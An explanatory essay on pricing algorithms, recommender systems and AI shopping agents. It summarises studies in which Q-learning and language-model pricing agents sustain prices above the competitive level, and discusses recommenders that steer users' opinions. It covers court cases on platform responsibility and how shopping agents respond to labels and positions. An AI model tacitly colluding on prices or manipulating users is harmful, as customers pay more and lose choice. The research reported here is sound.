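Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then examined them with learning switched off. Prices were again high, averaging about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The forced undercut produced the same drop and recovery and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

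The researchers then forced one program to raise its price for a period. In 94% of pairs, the other program cut its price in response, much as it did after an undercut. A seller who wanted to keep prices high would have little reason to punish a rival for charging more. About nine in ten pairs returned to the same price or cycle of prices from every possible starting situation, so they would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found something very similar in 92% of their sessions, but took it to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

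A rule that punishes every departure, upward or downward, could still deter undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore calculated the most profitable strategy against each finished program. On average, it earned 17.5% more than the partner's actual strategy. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy did not raise profits, but a better-planned series of prices did.

That is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which both programs played a best response in about half of the sessions and average losses were only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one price change at a time. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the available gain fell to 10.4%, so shorter training may explain part of the larger figure.

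Another test put the programs against a scripted rival that would keep its price high until a program undercut it, and charge the competitive price from then on. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut the rival within four periods and lost the high prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute all this to the decline in exploration. As random choices become rare, a pair of programs visits only a small part of each table, and the other cells contain little useful information. The programs keep charging high prices because they no longer try the alternatives. When the researchers paired programs from different runs without letting them learn again, average prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. Their explanation is consistent with research they cite by John Asker and colleagues, in which short-sighted programs reached competitive prices when they also calculated what each untried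 price would have earned.

The audit weakens the claim that these programs defend a high price as a cartel would. It doesn't weaken the evidence for adaptive agency, since the programs still learned their prices from experience. Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If high prices depend on a particular pair of programs, a new competitor or a change of software could lower them, at least until the programs adjust to each other again.

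### Language models that set prices

A large language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, and the notes it had written the period before. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

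Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive strategies and noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about collusion. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much later model.

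Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices by rewinding the runs to early periods and replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then priced higher than in the original run, by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which could itself have affected prices, but they did this in both cases, so it can't easily explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so an explicit plan to avoid one can be only part of the explanation.

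During a run, the price history and the notes change while the language model stays the same. If we count the notes as part of the agent, it adapts to results far faster than a Q-learning program does. But some of its behaviour comes from training before it entered the market.

In a more recent experiment, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four small, cheap models from different companies, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Each market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The table shows the averages over 20 runs when all four sellers used the same model.

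| Model | Profit gain | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |

The GPT markets had the lowest profit gain and the highest prices. Raising prices above the monopoly level drives away so many customers that sellers' profits fall. If competitive profit is 10 and monopoly profit is 20, as in the earlier example, a seller who charges so much that profit drops to 8 has a profit gain of −0.2. Someone who looked only at that number might think competition was fierce, even though customers would be worse off than under a monopoly.

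Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50 before seeing any sales, so they had not learned these prices from the market. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price then stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of competitive profit. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them, so there was little punishment to deter undercutting.

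When Lee mixed the models, the outcome depended on which ones were present. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had a profit gain of 0.92, while markets with one seller of each kind had a gain of 0.02. Gemini sellers kept prices up in markets they shared with DeepSeek or Claude sellers, but earned less than those rivals, which charged a few cents less and won more customers. A shop owner can therefore benefit from high prices that are mostly due to a competitor's software.

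### When every petrol station adopts

In a real market, a seller's profits can rise after it installs pricing software for two reasons. The software may respond better to demand, for instance by charging more on a busy holiday weekend, or it may weaken competition, so that sellers no longer undercut each other. The rise in profits alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany collects detailed fuel prices, but no public record shows which stations use the software. According to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it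 reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. For example, an ambitious new manager might both install the software and raise the station's margin, the difference between price and cost. The researchers therefore predicted adoption from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. If headquarters helps pay for the software, a station may adopt it for reasons unrelated to its manager. The results would be misleading if another change by the brand, such as a new loyalty scheme, raised its stations' margins at the same time.

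Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the algorithms, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that increase would be about 3 cents.

This pattern is fairly strong evidence that the software weakened competition rather than improving how stations responded to demand. If it mainly helped stations judge what drivers would pay, stations with no local rival should also have gained, as should a single adopter among two or three stations. Stations have little to gain from cutting prices if rivals match every cut within minutes, and Assad and colleagues found that where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately, but no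 more likely to answer a price increase.

The study is weaker evidence that the software learned to avoid competition. A fixed rule to match any price cut at once could have the same effect. The researchers could not see what rules the programs used or whether neighbouring stations used the same product. The software's developers say it learns from sales and runs mostly without human intervention. Their description makes adaptive agency plausible, but a researcher would need access to the programs to confirm it.

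### The advantage of a slow rival

Programs can also raise prices without learning and without punishing anyone. As Spann and colleagues recount, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers selling them. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but the intervals varied widely between retailers. According to Lee's summary, they concluded that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others.

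An invented example shows how speed can have this effect. Two shops sell similar packs of allergy tablets. Each sells 42 packs a day, minus 4 for every dollar of its own markup over cost, plus 2 for every dollar of the other shop's markup. If they set prices at the same time, each earns the most profit with a $7 markup when the other's markup is also $7.

Suppose one shop sets its price once a week and the other uses a program that responds every hour. If the slow shop's markup is m dollars, the program's best response is a markup of 5.25 + 0.25m dollars. The slow shop knows that if it raises its markup, the program will raise its own by a quarter as much. The slow shop's best markup is therefore $7.50, and the program responds with about $7.13.

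| | Both set prices together | One shop responds faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow shop's markup | $7.00 | $7.50 |
| Fast shop's markup | $7.00 | $7.13 |
| Slow shop's daily profit | $196 | $197 |
| Fast shop's daily profit | $196 | $203 |

Both shops charge more and earn more. Each shop does what is best for it, given how the other will respond, and the program only follows a formula. The program has difference-making agency without adaptive agency. Demand is the same in both columns, so better response to demand can't explain the increase either.

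Brown and MacKay's work therefore shows that differences in how quickly retailers change prices could raise prices, even without collusion or better response to demand. The timing data support the assumption that retailers differ in speed, but estimating how much this difference contributes to any particular price requires a model of how the retailers compete.

### Software that sets rents

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim collected data on when American property managers adopted software that recommends rents. Spann and colleagues report that by 2019, at least 25% of the buildings in that data used it, and these contained 34% of the apartments. Rents in buildings with the software responded more to booms and busts than rents in other buildings in the same market.

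This is good evidence that the software responds to demand. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports that defenders cite this kind of evidence to argue that such software can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts make collusion harder, because a seller who can predict a busy period has more to gain from undercutting rivals during it.

Landlords may be coordinating even if their rents respond to market conditions. A single owner of every building in a city would also lower rents in a recession and raise them in a boom, but from a higher starting point. Suppose competing landlords would charge $1,500 in a normal year and $1,350 in a recession, while landlords who coordinated would charge $1,600 and $1,440. Rents fall by 10% in both cases. To detect coordination, researchers have to estimate what each landlord would have charged independently,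 which is much harder than comparing how fast rents move.

Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, cite Calder-Wang and Kim's study, among others, as suggestive evidence that adoption accompanies higher and more synchronised prices. Calder-Wang and Kim's study does not separate the two explanations as clearly as the petrol study does. Coordination might also work differently among landlords. If many of them use software from the same company, as tenants suing the supplier RealPage have alleged, information can pass through that company, and the programs would not need to learn from each other's prices.

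### What the recommender rewards

On a large platform, the profit from a high price depends partly on whether shoppers see the product. Xu and colleagues simulated a market in which sellers used Q-learning to set prices, while the platform's recommender system chose which products to show each shopper. They used real data to model shoppers' behaviour, including the effort of looking through a list.

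When the recommender selected products to maximise the platform's revenue, prices were higher than in a market where products were displayed at random. When it selected products to maximise the benefit to shoppers, prices were lower and the sellers' programs did not collude. Mixing the two aims led to prices in between. The sellers' programs used the same learning method throughout, but the recommender changed which prices earned a profit, and so changed what the programs learned. The platform's managers could therefore raise or lower prices without setting any themselves.

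The sellers in the simulation used Q-learning, so the doubts about how often firms use it apply here too. But the main results also held when Xu and colleagues replaced Q-learning with a simpler learning method that does not look ahead.

They also found that showing shoppers more products does not always help them, even if the recommender is designed to. Suppose a page has room for only two kettles. A seller who raises the price of a red kettle from $35 to $45 may disappear from most shoppers' pages, and the seller's program will learn that $45 earns little. If the page shows 20 kettles, people who love the red one will still find it, and the program may learn that $45 is profitable. In the simulations, the harm to shoppers from higher prices could outweigh the benefit of wider choice when products differed a lot, because shoppers with strong tastes were less put off by a high price.

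## Is it the algorithm that acts, or the firm behind it?

In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, a platform's managers could raise prices across a market by changing what the recommender rewarded. A customer who paid more would blame the platform, and most people would agree with her. The most serious objection to the agentic-algorithm view is that what the software does should be attributed to the firm, which chooses what the software maximises, decides when to switch it on, and keeps the profit. Calling the software an agent makes it harder to see who is responsible, which may suit the firm.

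This argument conflates the claim that a firm did whatever its software did with the claim that the firm is responsible for it. A dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone, even though the owner did not do the biting. Similarly, a firm can be responsible for software that acts, so the worry about blame is not in itself a reason to deny that software acts. Whether the firm also did what its software did depends on the case.

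### The owner's own products

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, next to those of other companies. Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own products in rankings or recommendations. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to collect search results and found that Amazon's brands ranked above products with similar observable features. The boost in prominence was 30% to 60% of the boost that sponsored products get.

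In a study of more than 8 million search results, described by Garcia Pires and colleagues, Joel Waldfogel found that Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher on average than similar products from other sellers. The gap narrowed after September 2023, when the European Commission named Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that brings a ban on favoring its own products. If the designation caused the change, this is good evidence that Amazon was behind the ranking, because the ranking changed when the company's incentives changed.

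According to *Steering in One Click*, when Amazon's software chooses an offer for the Buy Box, it treats a rival seller with a perfect record as if the seller's price were 16% higher, even when the seller uses Amazon's warehouses. For a seller that ships its own goods, the figure is 46%. If Amazon charges $50 for a kettle, a seller using Amazon's warehouses would have to charge about $43 to match Amazon's offer, and one shipping its own goods would have to charge about $34.

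*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) reports almost no self-preferencing in Amazon's search results after accounting for attributes that can legitimately affect a recommendation. The result depends heavily on which attributes count as legitimate. Suppose an Amazon kettle sells well because it was at the top of the page last year. Researchers who control for past sales will conclude that the kettle deserves its place, but without that control they may mistake a popular product for a favoured one.

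A platform may also give its own products a real advantage without anyone choosing to. Garcia Pires and colleagues point out that a platform has complete descriptions of its own products, while outside sellers often describe theirs badly. Software that matches products by their descriptions will then show the platform's products more often, and the resulting clicks will push them further up the rankings. Managers could still discover the advantage by checking.

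Self-preferencing does not have to hurt shoppers either. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, paid frequent Amazon customers to install an extension that hid Amazon's brands from one group, random products from another and nothing from a third. Shoppers who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and ratings but fewer reviews, and did not spend more time searching. The researchers used a demand model to estimate that removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search, in the categories they studied.

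In the same model, moving Amazon's brands down the page slightly reduced consumer surplus, because some shoppers prefer those brands and benefit from finding them near the top. The study covers short-run effects only, so it can't show whether rivals would develop better products if they ranked higher. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after completing the research.)

### Two rankings of the same lotteries

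Researchers can rarely see what a commercial ranking maximises. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) solved this problem by building two algorithms for a laboratory experiment. Participants first showed their attitude to risk by stating the guaranteed sum they would accept instead of a 50–50 chance of $10 or nothing. They then chose repeatedly from lists of ten lotteries, each paying $10, $5 or nothing.

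One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other also took into account what each lottery would cost a platform that had to pay the prizes:

platform's score = (c / 10)<sup>1 − ω</sup> − v / 10

Here c is the certain sum that the participant would value as much as the lottery, v is the lottery's average payout, and ω measures the participant's dislike of risk. Suppose Rosa would accept $2.50 instead of the 50–50 chance of $10, so ω is 0.5. She can choose between a certain $5 and a lottery with a 50% chance of $10, a 45% chance of $5 and a 5% chance of nothing.

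| | Certain $5 | Riskier lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payout | $5.00 | $7.25 |
| Value to Rosa | $5.00 | $6.69 |
| Platform's score | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The first algorithm ranks the riskier lottery higher because it is better for Rosa. The second ranks the certain $5 higher because it costs the platform $2.25 less.

The 284 participants chose the top lottery 45% of the time when the list was ordered to benefit them, and 21% of the time when it was ordered to benefit the platform. They evidently noticed a difference and looked further down the platform's list, but the lotteries they chose from it were still worth 57 cents less to them on average.

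Both conditions drew lotteries from the same sets and differed only in the objective. Neither algorithm learned anything during the experiment, so the loss clearly came from the objective that Schleef had written.

Some reformers want platforms to let customers choose between recommendation systems. To test whether people would choose well, Schleef gave each participant $1 to spend on raising the chance of getting one algorithm for the last ten rounds. They paid an average of 14 cents for the better algorithm, but the amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Based on payouts alone, the difference between the algorithms was too small to justify paying anything. Participants knew only that the algorithms differed, and a description of each might have helped. Without such descriptions, customers may put little pressure on a firm to offer a fairer ranking.

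### Whose tool is an advertising system?

It is harder to tell who is acting when one company owns the software and another uses it. A company that advertises on Facebook tells Meta, Facebook's owner, what it wants, such as sales or app installations, and how much it will spend. Meta's software then decides whom to show the advertisement to and how much to bid for each opportunity in an auction that Meta also runs. Posts from the user's friends compete in the same auction, at values that Meta's software assigns, so the auction also determines whether the next item on the screen is an advertisement.

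In 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported that over 90% of British advertisers on Facebook used default bidding, which does not let them set a maximum bid. Newer products automate more of the work. In Meta's automated campaigns for apps, advertisers can't choose an audience by gender, interests or behaviour, and can set an age limit only to meet legal requirements.

Advertising staff have mixed feelings about this loss of control, which some researchers call de-agencing. One search advertising specialist used to think that experienced people bid better than Google's software, but now thinks the software is better. Another practitioner dislikes the lack of control and jokes about not having a job in two years. Many practitioners leave a new campaign alone for at least a week so the software can learn.

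The control that staff lost seems to have gone mainly to the companies that own the software. In 2019 Facebook planned to make automatic budgeting compulsory but dropped the plan after advertisers objected. In late 2023 Google let advertisers opt out of certain partner sites after a small firm alleged that search advertisements were appearing next to pornography. In both cases advertisers kept or regained some control because the platform changed its policy.

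A third company can also change how much control advertisers have. In April 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking people outside the app, and most people refused. Meta could no longer connect many advertisements to individual purchases, so it relied more on statistical models, which need larger audiences and work badly with narrow, hand-picked ones.

Some results suit none of these companies. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that Facebook showed a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science to more men than women. Women are usually more expensive to reach, so software designed to get the most views from a budget will tend to show an advertisement to men. For example, if a view costs 10 cents for a man and 12.5 cents for a woman, $100 buys 1,000 views by men but only 800 by women.

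The advertiser can blame Meta's software, and Meta can reply that it spent the money efficiently, as the advertiser wanted. Other advertisers contributed by bidding up the price of reaching women, though they had probably never heard of the science campaign. None of them chose to show the advertisement mainly to men, so none is responsible for that result in the way Schleef was. But Meta could have found the problem by counting who saw the advertisement, which is a good reason to hold it responsible.

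### A price that Olive did not choose

High prices that programs learn to set raise the same difficulty. Suppose Olive and Sam, the umbrella sellers, each install a program that learns to maximise profit, and the programs settle at $20. Olive did not choose $20 or tell her program to punish Sam's price cuts, and she has never seen his program. She did authorise her program to set prices, but she would have authorised $14 just as readily. She chose only the program's goal, unlike a crane operator, who decides where the beam goes.

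Olive's responsibility depends on what she could have known. Before researchers showed that learning programs could do this, a shopkeeper could reasonably say that the high price had surprised her. That excuse is weaker now, especially for a large firm that can test its program in a simulation, compare its margins with those in similar markets, or set a price ceiling. An owner can therefore become more responsible for the same program as people learn more about such programs.

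Responsibility may also be hard to divide between sellers. Lee's mixed markets showed that a shop's customers might pay too much mainly because of software another shop installed.

Nobody chose the result in these cases, but that alone doesn't make the software an agent, since nobody chooses a landslide either. To show that software acts, we need evidence about how it behaves.

### Would it change its policy?

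In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that could supply this evidence. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

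Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the intended side only 75% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the experimenter reduces the chance that the cheese is on the right to 10%, the same move gives the mouse only a 30% chance. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the change will go left instead.

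Two further checks show what the mouse is aiming at. First, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops caring how the ice affects its position, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Second, the experimenter ensures that the mouse's choice of direction has no effect on anything that follows. If the mouse was choosing a direction to get cheese, its choice should no longer respond to changes in where the cheese is. If the choice merely followed events, it would still respond.

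Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option. The procedure requires more than adaptive agency, because the change has to serve a goal. But a system can pass without understanding its goal or having reasons in the way a person does.

The kettle shop's best-seller rule fails the test. Suppose the sixty undecided shoppers start buying whichever kettle comes last. If A is first on Monday, B sells 80, so the rule puts B first on Tuesday. A then sells 80 and returns to the top on Wednesday. The page changes every day, but the policy of putting yesterday's best-seller first stays the same.

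Kenton and colleagues give the similar case of a thermostat connected to a heater that has begun to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, the best-seller rule and a manager who would rewrite it together form an agent. Here the test supports attribution, since only the manager adapts.

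If a recommender retrains every Sunday and shoppers start responding differently to the page on Monday, its model doesn't change until the following Sunday, so the model by itself is not an agent. The model and its training process together may be an agent, even if no person decides on the new ranking.

The answer also depends on where the recommender's data come from. A recommender that learns only from another shop's records will keep revising its list even if nobody ever sees it. Its ranking follows what people click on but is not aimed at getting clicks. There is a much stronger case for calling a recommender an agent if it tries out different lists on its own customers and learns from the results.

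A price-setter that is still learning and trying new prices passes the test most easily. If Sam's program stopped responding to price cuts, undercutting would become profitable, and Olive's program could change its policy to do so. Once Olive switches learning off, her program will always respond to the same prices in the same way. Kenton and colleagues make this distinction for reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, where they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy.

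| System | By itself | As part of a larger system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ranking rule | Not an agent | An agent together with designers who would rewrite it |
| Recommender between retrainings | Not an agent | May be an agent together with its training process |
| Price-setter that is still learning | An agent, if it keeps trying other prices | Its owner may be an agent as well |
| Price-setter with learning switched off | Not an agent | An agent together with its training process |

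The test can also detect an aim that designers tried to remove. Some researchers worried that recommenders would push people towards more extreme opinions because these make clicks easier to predict. They proposed a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not raise its score. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks, some of which came from people whom earlier recommendations had influenced, so the predictions would include the effects of that influence. If people began to respond to influence differently, the recommender's policy would change, which suggests that it is still influencing them in a goal-directed way.

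An outsider would find it hard to run these tests on a commercial system, because they would have to change how the system's actions affect the world and then let it learn. Kenton and colleagues also accept that the results depend on which variables the analyst includes. Still, the test gives a reason to reject the claim that only firms act. Olive's program can be an agent without changing her responsibility, and Olive can be one too, because she would replace the program if it lost money.

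### The "neutral tools" defence

American courts have been deciding cases about "neutral tools" since 2008, and websites use the phrase there to avoid responsibility. If a website supplied only a neutral tool, the person to sue is the user who posted the harmful material. In philosophy, by contrast, Pitt calls technology neutral in order to hold people responsible for what they do with it.

The defence comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which a website does not count as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provides. The website loses this protection for content it helped develop.

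Courts have had to decide what counts as help. Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had helped to develop content that was allegedly discriminatory. It was still protected for a box in which users could write whatever they liked, and the court described ordinary search engines as neutral tools. (Roommates.com eventually won, because the court decided in 2012 that the housing law did not cover the choice of a housemate.)

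In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's software had recommended Hamas's material to people likely to support it. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Facebook. The majority held that matching content with users was part of publishing and that the software treated Hamas's posts like any others. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed in part because he thought Facebook sends its own message when it suggests a friend or a group.

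In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub, the Supreme Court similarly described recommendation algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure and as "agnostic" about the nature of the content. But the Court was deciding whether the companies had knowingly helped the attackers, so it did not settle what Section 230 covers.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that a recommendation made by TikTok's software was the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims based on it. A ten-year-old girl had died after the software recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court suggested that the result might have been different if she had searched for the video. The decision allowed the case to continue without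 finding TikTok liable.

The *Force* majority saw the algorithm as only passing on other people's posts, while the *Anderson* court saw it as adding a message. Neither court treated the algorithm itself as the speaker. The difficulty with *Anderson* is that every page has some order, so if ordering is always the site's own speech, Section 230 protects very little.

The argument has continued in 2026, and Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the broad protection. Techdirt also reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled in August that Section 230 is a defence against liability but not an immunity from being sued. The ruling could make it harder for companies to end cases before they become expensive.

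In the same month, a federal court in San Jose refused to block a Californian law that restricts children's access to personalised feeds. The law requires verifiable parental consent and, according to Techdirt, limits children to an hour a day by default. The companies had challenged it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) reports that in September a group of law professors told the Ninth Circuit that the amendment protects judgements about which messages fit together in a compilation.

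If a feed expresses a company's judgement, the company has a stronger claim to free speech but a weaker claim to have supplied a neutral tool. The outcome in *Anderson* depended on this tension, since the Third Circuit relied on a Supreme Court decision that had treated curating feeds as expression.

### Landlords, hotels and a shared supplier

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. Olive and Sam have not made one, so their customers would probably have no claim under it, however high the price of umbrellas went. They would lose because the law allows competitors to set similar prices independently, not because the court had found the software responsible.

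Sellers who use the same supplier are more exposed to antitrust claims. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued Las Vegas Strip hotels that licensed pricing software from the same company, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the licences restrained trade. The hotels did not have to follow the software's recommendations, and the guests had not shown in their complaint that it gave one hotel's confidential information to another.

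Shared information was central to the cases about RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. Tenants alleged that RealPage and about 50 large landlords had used the software to push rents up together. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved a settlement with the tenants. A legal expert quoted in the article says the settlement is not necessarily "the final word" on algorithmic pricing.

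The settlement does not establish that the software raised anyone's rent. The notice to tenants on the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the companies deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The companies also agreed to change their business practices.

Governments have also brought cases. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and would let RealPage train its models only on private data at least a year old. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that one large landlord agreed to pay $7 million in penalties. These agreements restrict RealPage and its customers, and none required a court to decide whether the software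 was an agent.

Some states have passed laws on shared pricing software. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids companies to use a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. In 2025, New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. The ban covers landlords who act with reckless disregard as well as those who know what the software is doing, so landlords can't avoid liability simply by refusing to find out.

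Neither law clearly covers Olive and Sam, whose programs come from different suppliers and learn only from prices that anyone in the square can see. Legislators could cover them by requiring sellers to test learning programs before use, or to act when their margins rise without explanation. The EU's ban on self-preferencing already works similarly, since it applies to what a platform's ranking does, whether or not a manager intended it.

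## What changes when software does the shopping?

A recommender can put a kettle at the top of the page, and a pricing program can set what it costs, but a person still decides whether to buy it. An AI shopping agent, which is software built on a language model that searches, compares and buys on a person's behalf, takes over much of that decision. Suppose Nora asks for a quiet kettle for under $40 by Friday. The agent goes through roughly four steps:

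1. It turns the request into criteria. The price and the date are clear, but it has to guess how quiet is quiet enough and whether Nora minds plastic.
2. It searches, either by opening shops' web pages or by requesting product data directly from their systems.
3. It compares what it finds and settles on one kettle. If that kettle can't arrive until Monday, it looks for another.
4. It fills in the order form and pays, often after asking Nora to approve.

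MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) describes how Meta's agent, Muse, shops for its users. Each user's Muse runs on a remote computer with its own browser, so it keeps working after she locks her phone. It can haggle on Facebook Marketplace. In Britain it pays through a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe or with details saved in Shopify's Shop Pay, but only after the user approves the order.

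A shopper who approves a purchase decides much less than one who chooses it. A shop's recommender might show Nora 20 kettles out of 200, in an order that favours some of them, and let her compare them. An agent may show her a basket containing one kettle. She will notice if it is bright green, but she can't tell from the basket that another shop had a quieter one for $5 less.

### Five cents in every hundred dollars

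CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported that Muse launched in the United States in September 2026 and reached the top of the App Store. OpenAI announced a rival, Dots, at the end of that month, and The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that both have now launched in Britain. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. That figure presumably includes many people who only wanted gift ideas from a chatbot.

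Far fewer people let an agent buy anything. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, agents placed $20 million in orders through Stripe, or about 5 cents for every $100 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe had processed over the same days a year earlier. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, takes both totals from the *New York Times*. Agents can pay in other ways, but Yang, in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, describes Stripe as the leader in this business, so the share would probably still be small if the others were counted.

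Agent use is growing quickly from this low base. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*, reports Stripe data showing that agents spent 95% more on Black Friday than on the Friday before, and that a third of the people using them were first-time users. Part of the increase in spending must be due to Black Friday discounts, since people without agents also spend more that day.

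### A shop built for experiments

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop to find out how agents choose. Each page showed an agent eight products, and the agent picked one. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels at random. Each label marked a product as sponsored, low in stock, or endorsed by the platform as an "Overall Pick".

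The researchers summarised each agent's behaviour with a standard model of choice. Every product *j* gets a score V<sub>j</sub>, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus the appeal of the product itself. The chance that the agent picks it is

e<sup>V<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>V<sub>k</sub></sup>,

where the sum runs over all the products on the page. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by e<sup>1.06</sup>, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The label raises them to 2.9 to 9, which is a chance of 24%.

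The table shows what happens to a product that starts with a 10% chance when one thing about it changes.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were also more likely to choose cheaper products and products with more reviews, but they differed in how they weighed price against other features. A seller with the "Overall Pick" label could charge an estimated 92% more and keep the same chance of a sale to Claude Sonnet 4, so a $20 tube of toothpaste could cost about $38. The estimate was 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

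Position strongly affected the models' choices, as it does for human shoppers, but the best position depended on the model. All three models favoured the top row. Within it, according to Columbia Business School, GPT-4.1 favoured the left, Claude Sonnet 4 the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Page layout can't be the whole cause, because similar biases appeared when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list.

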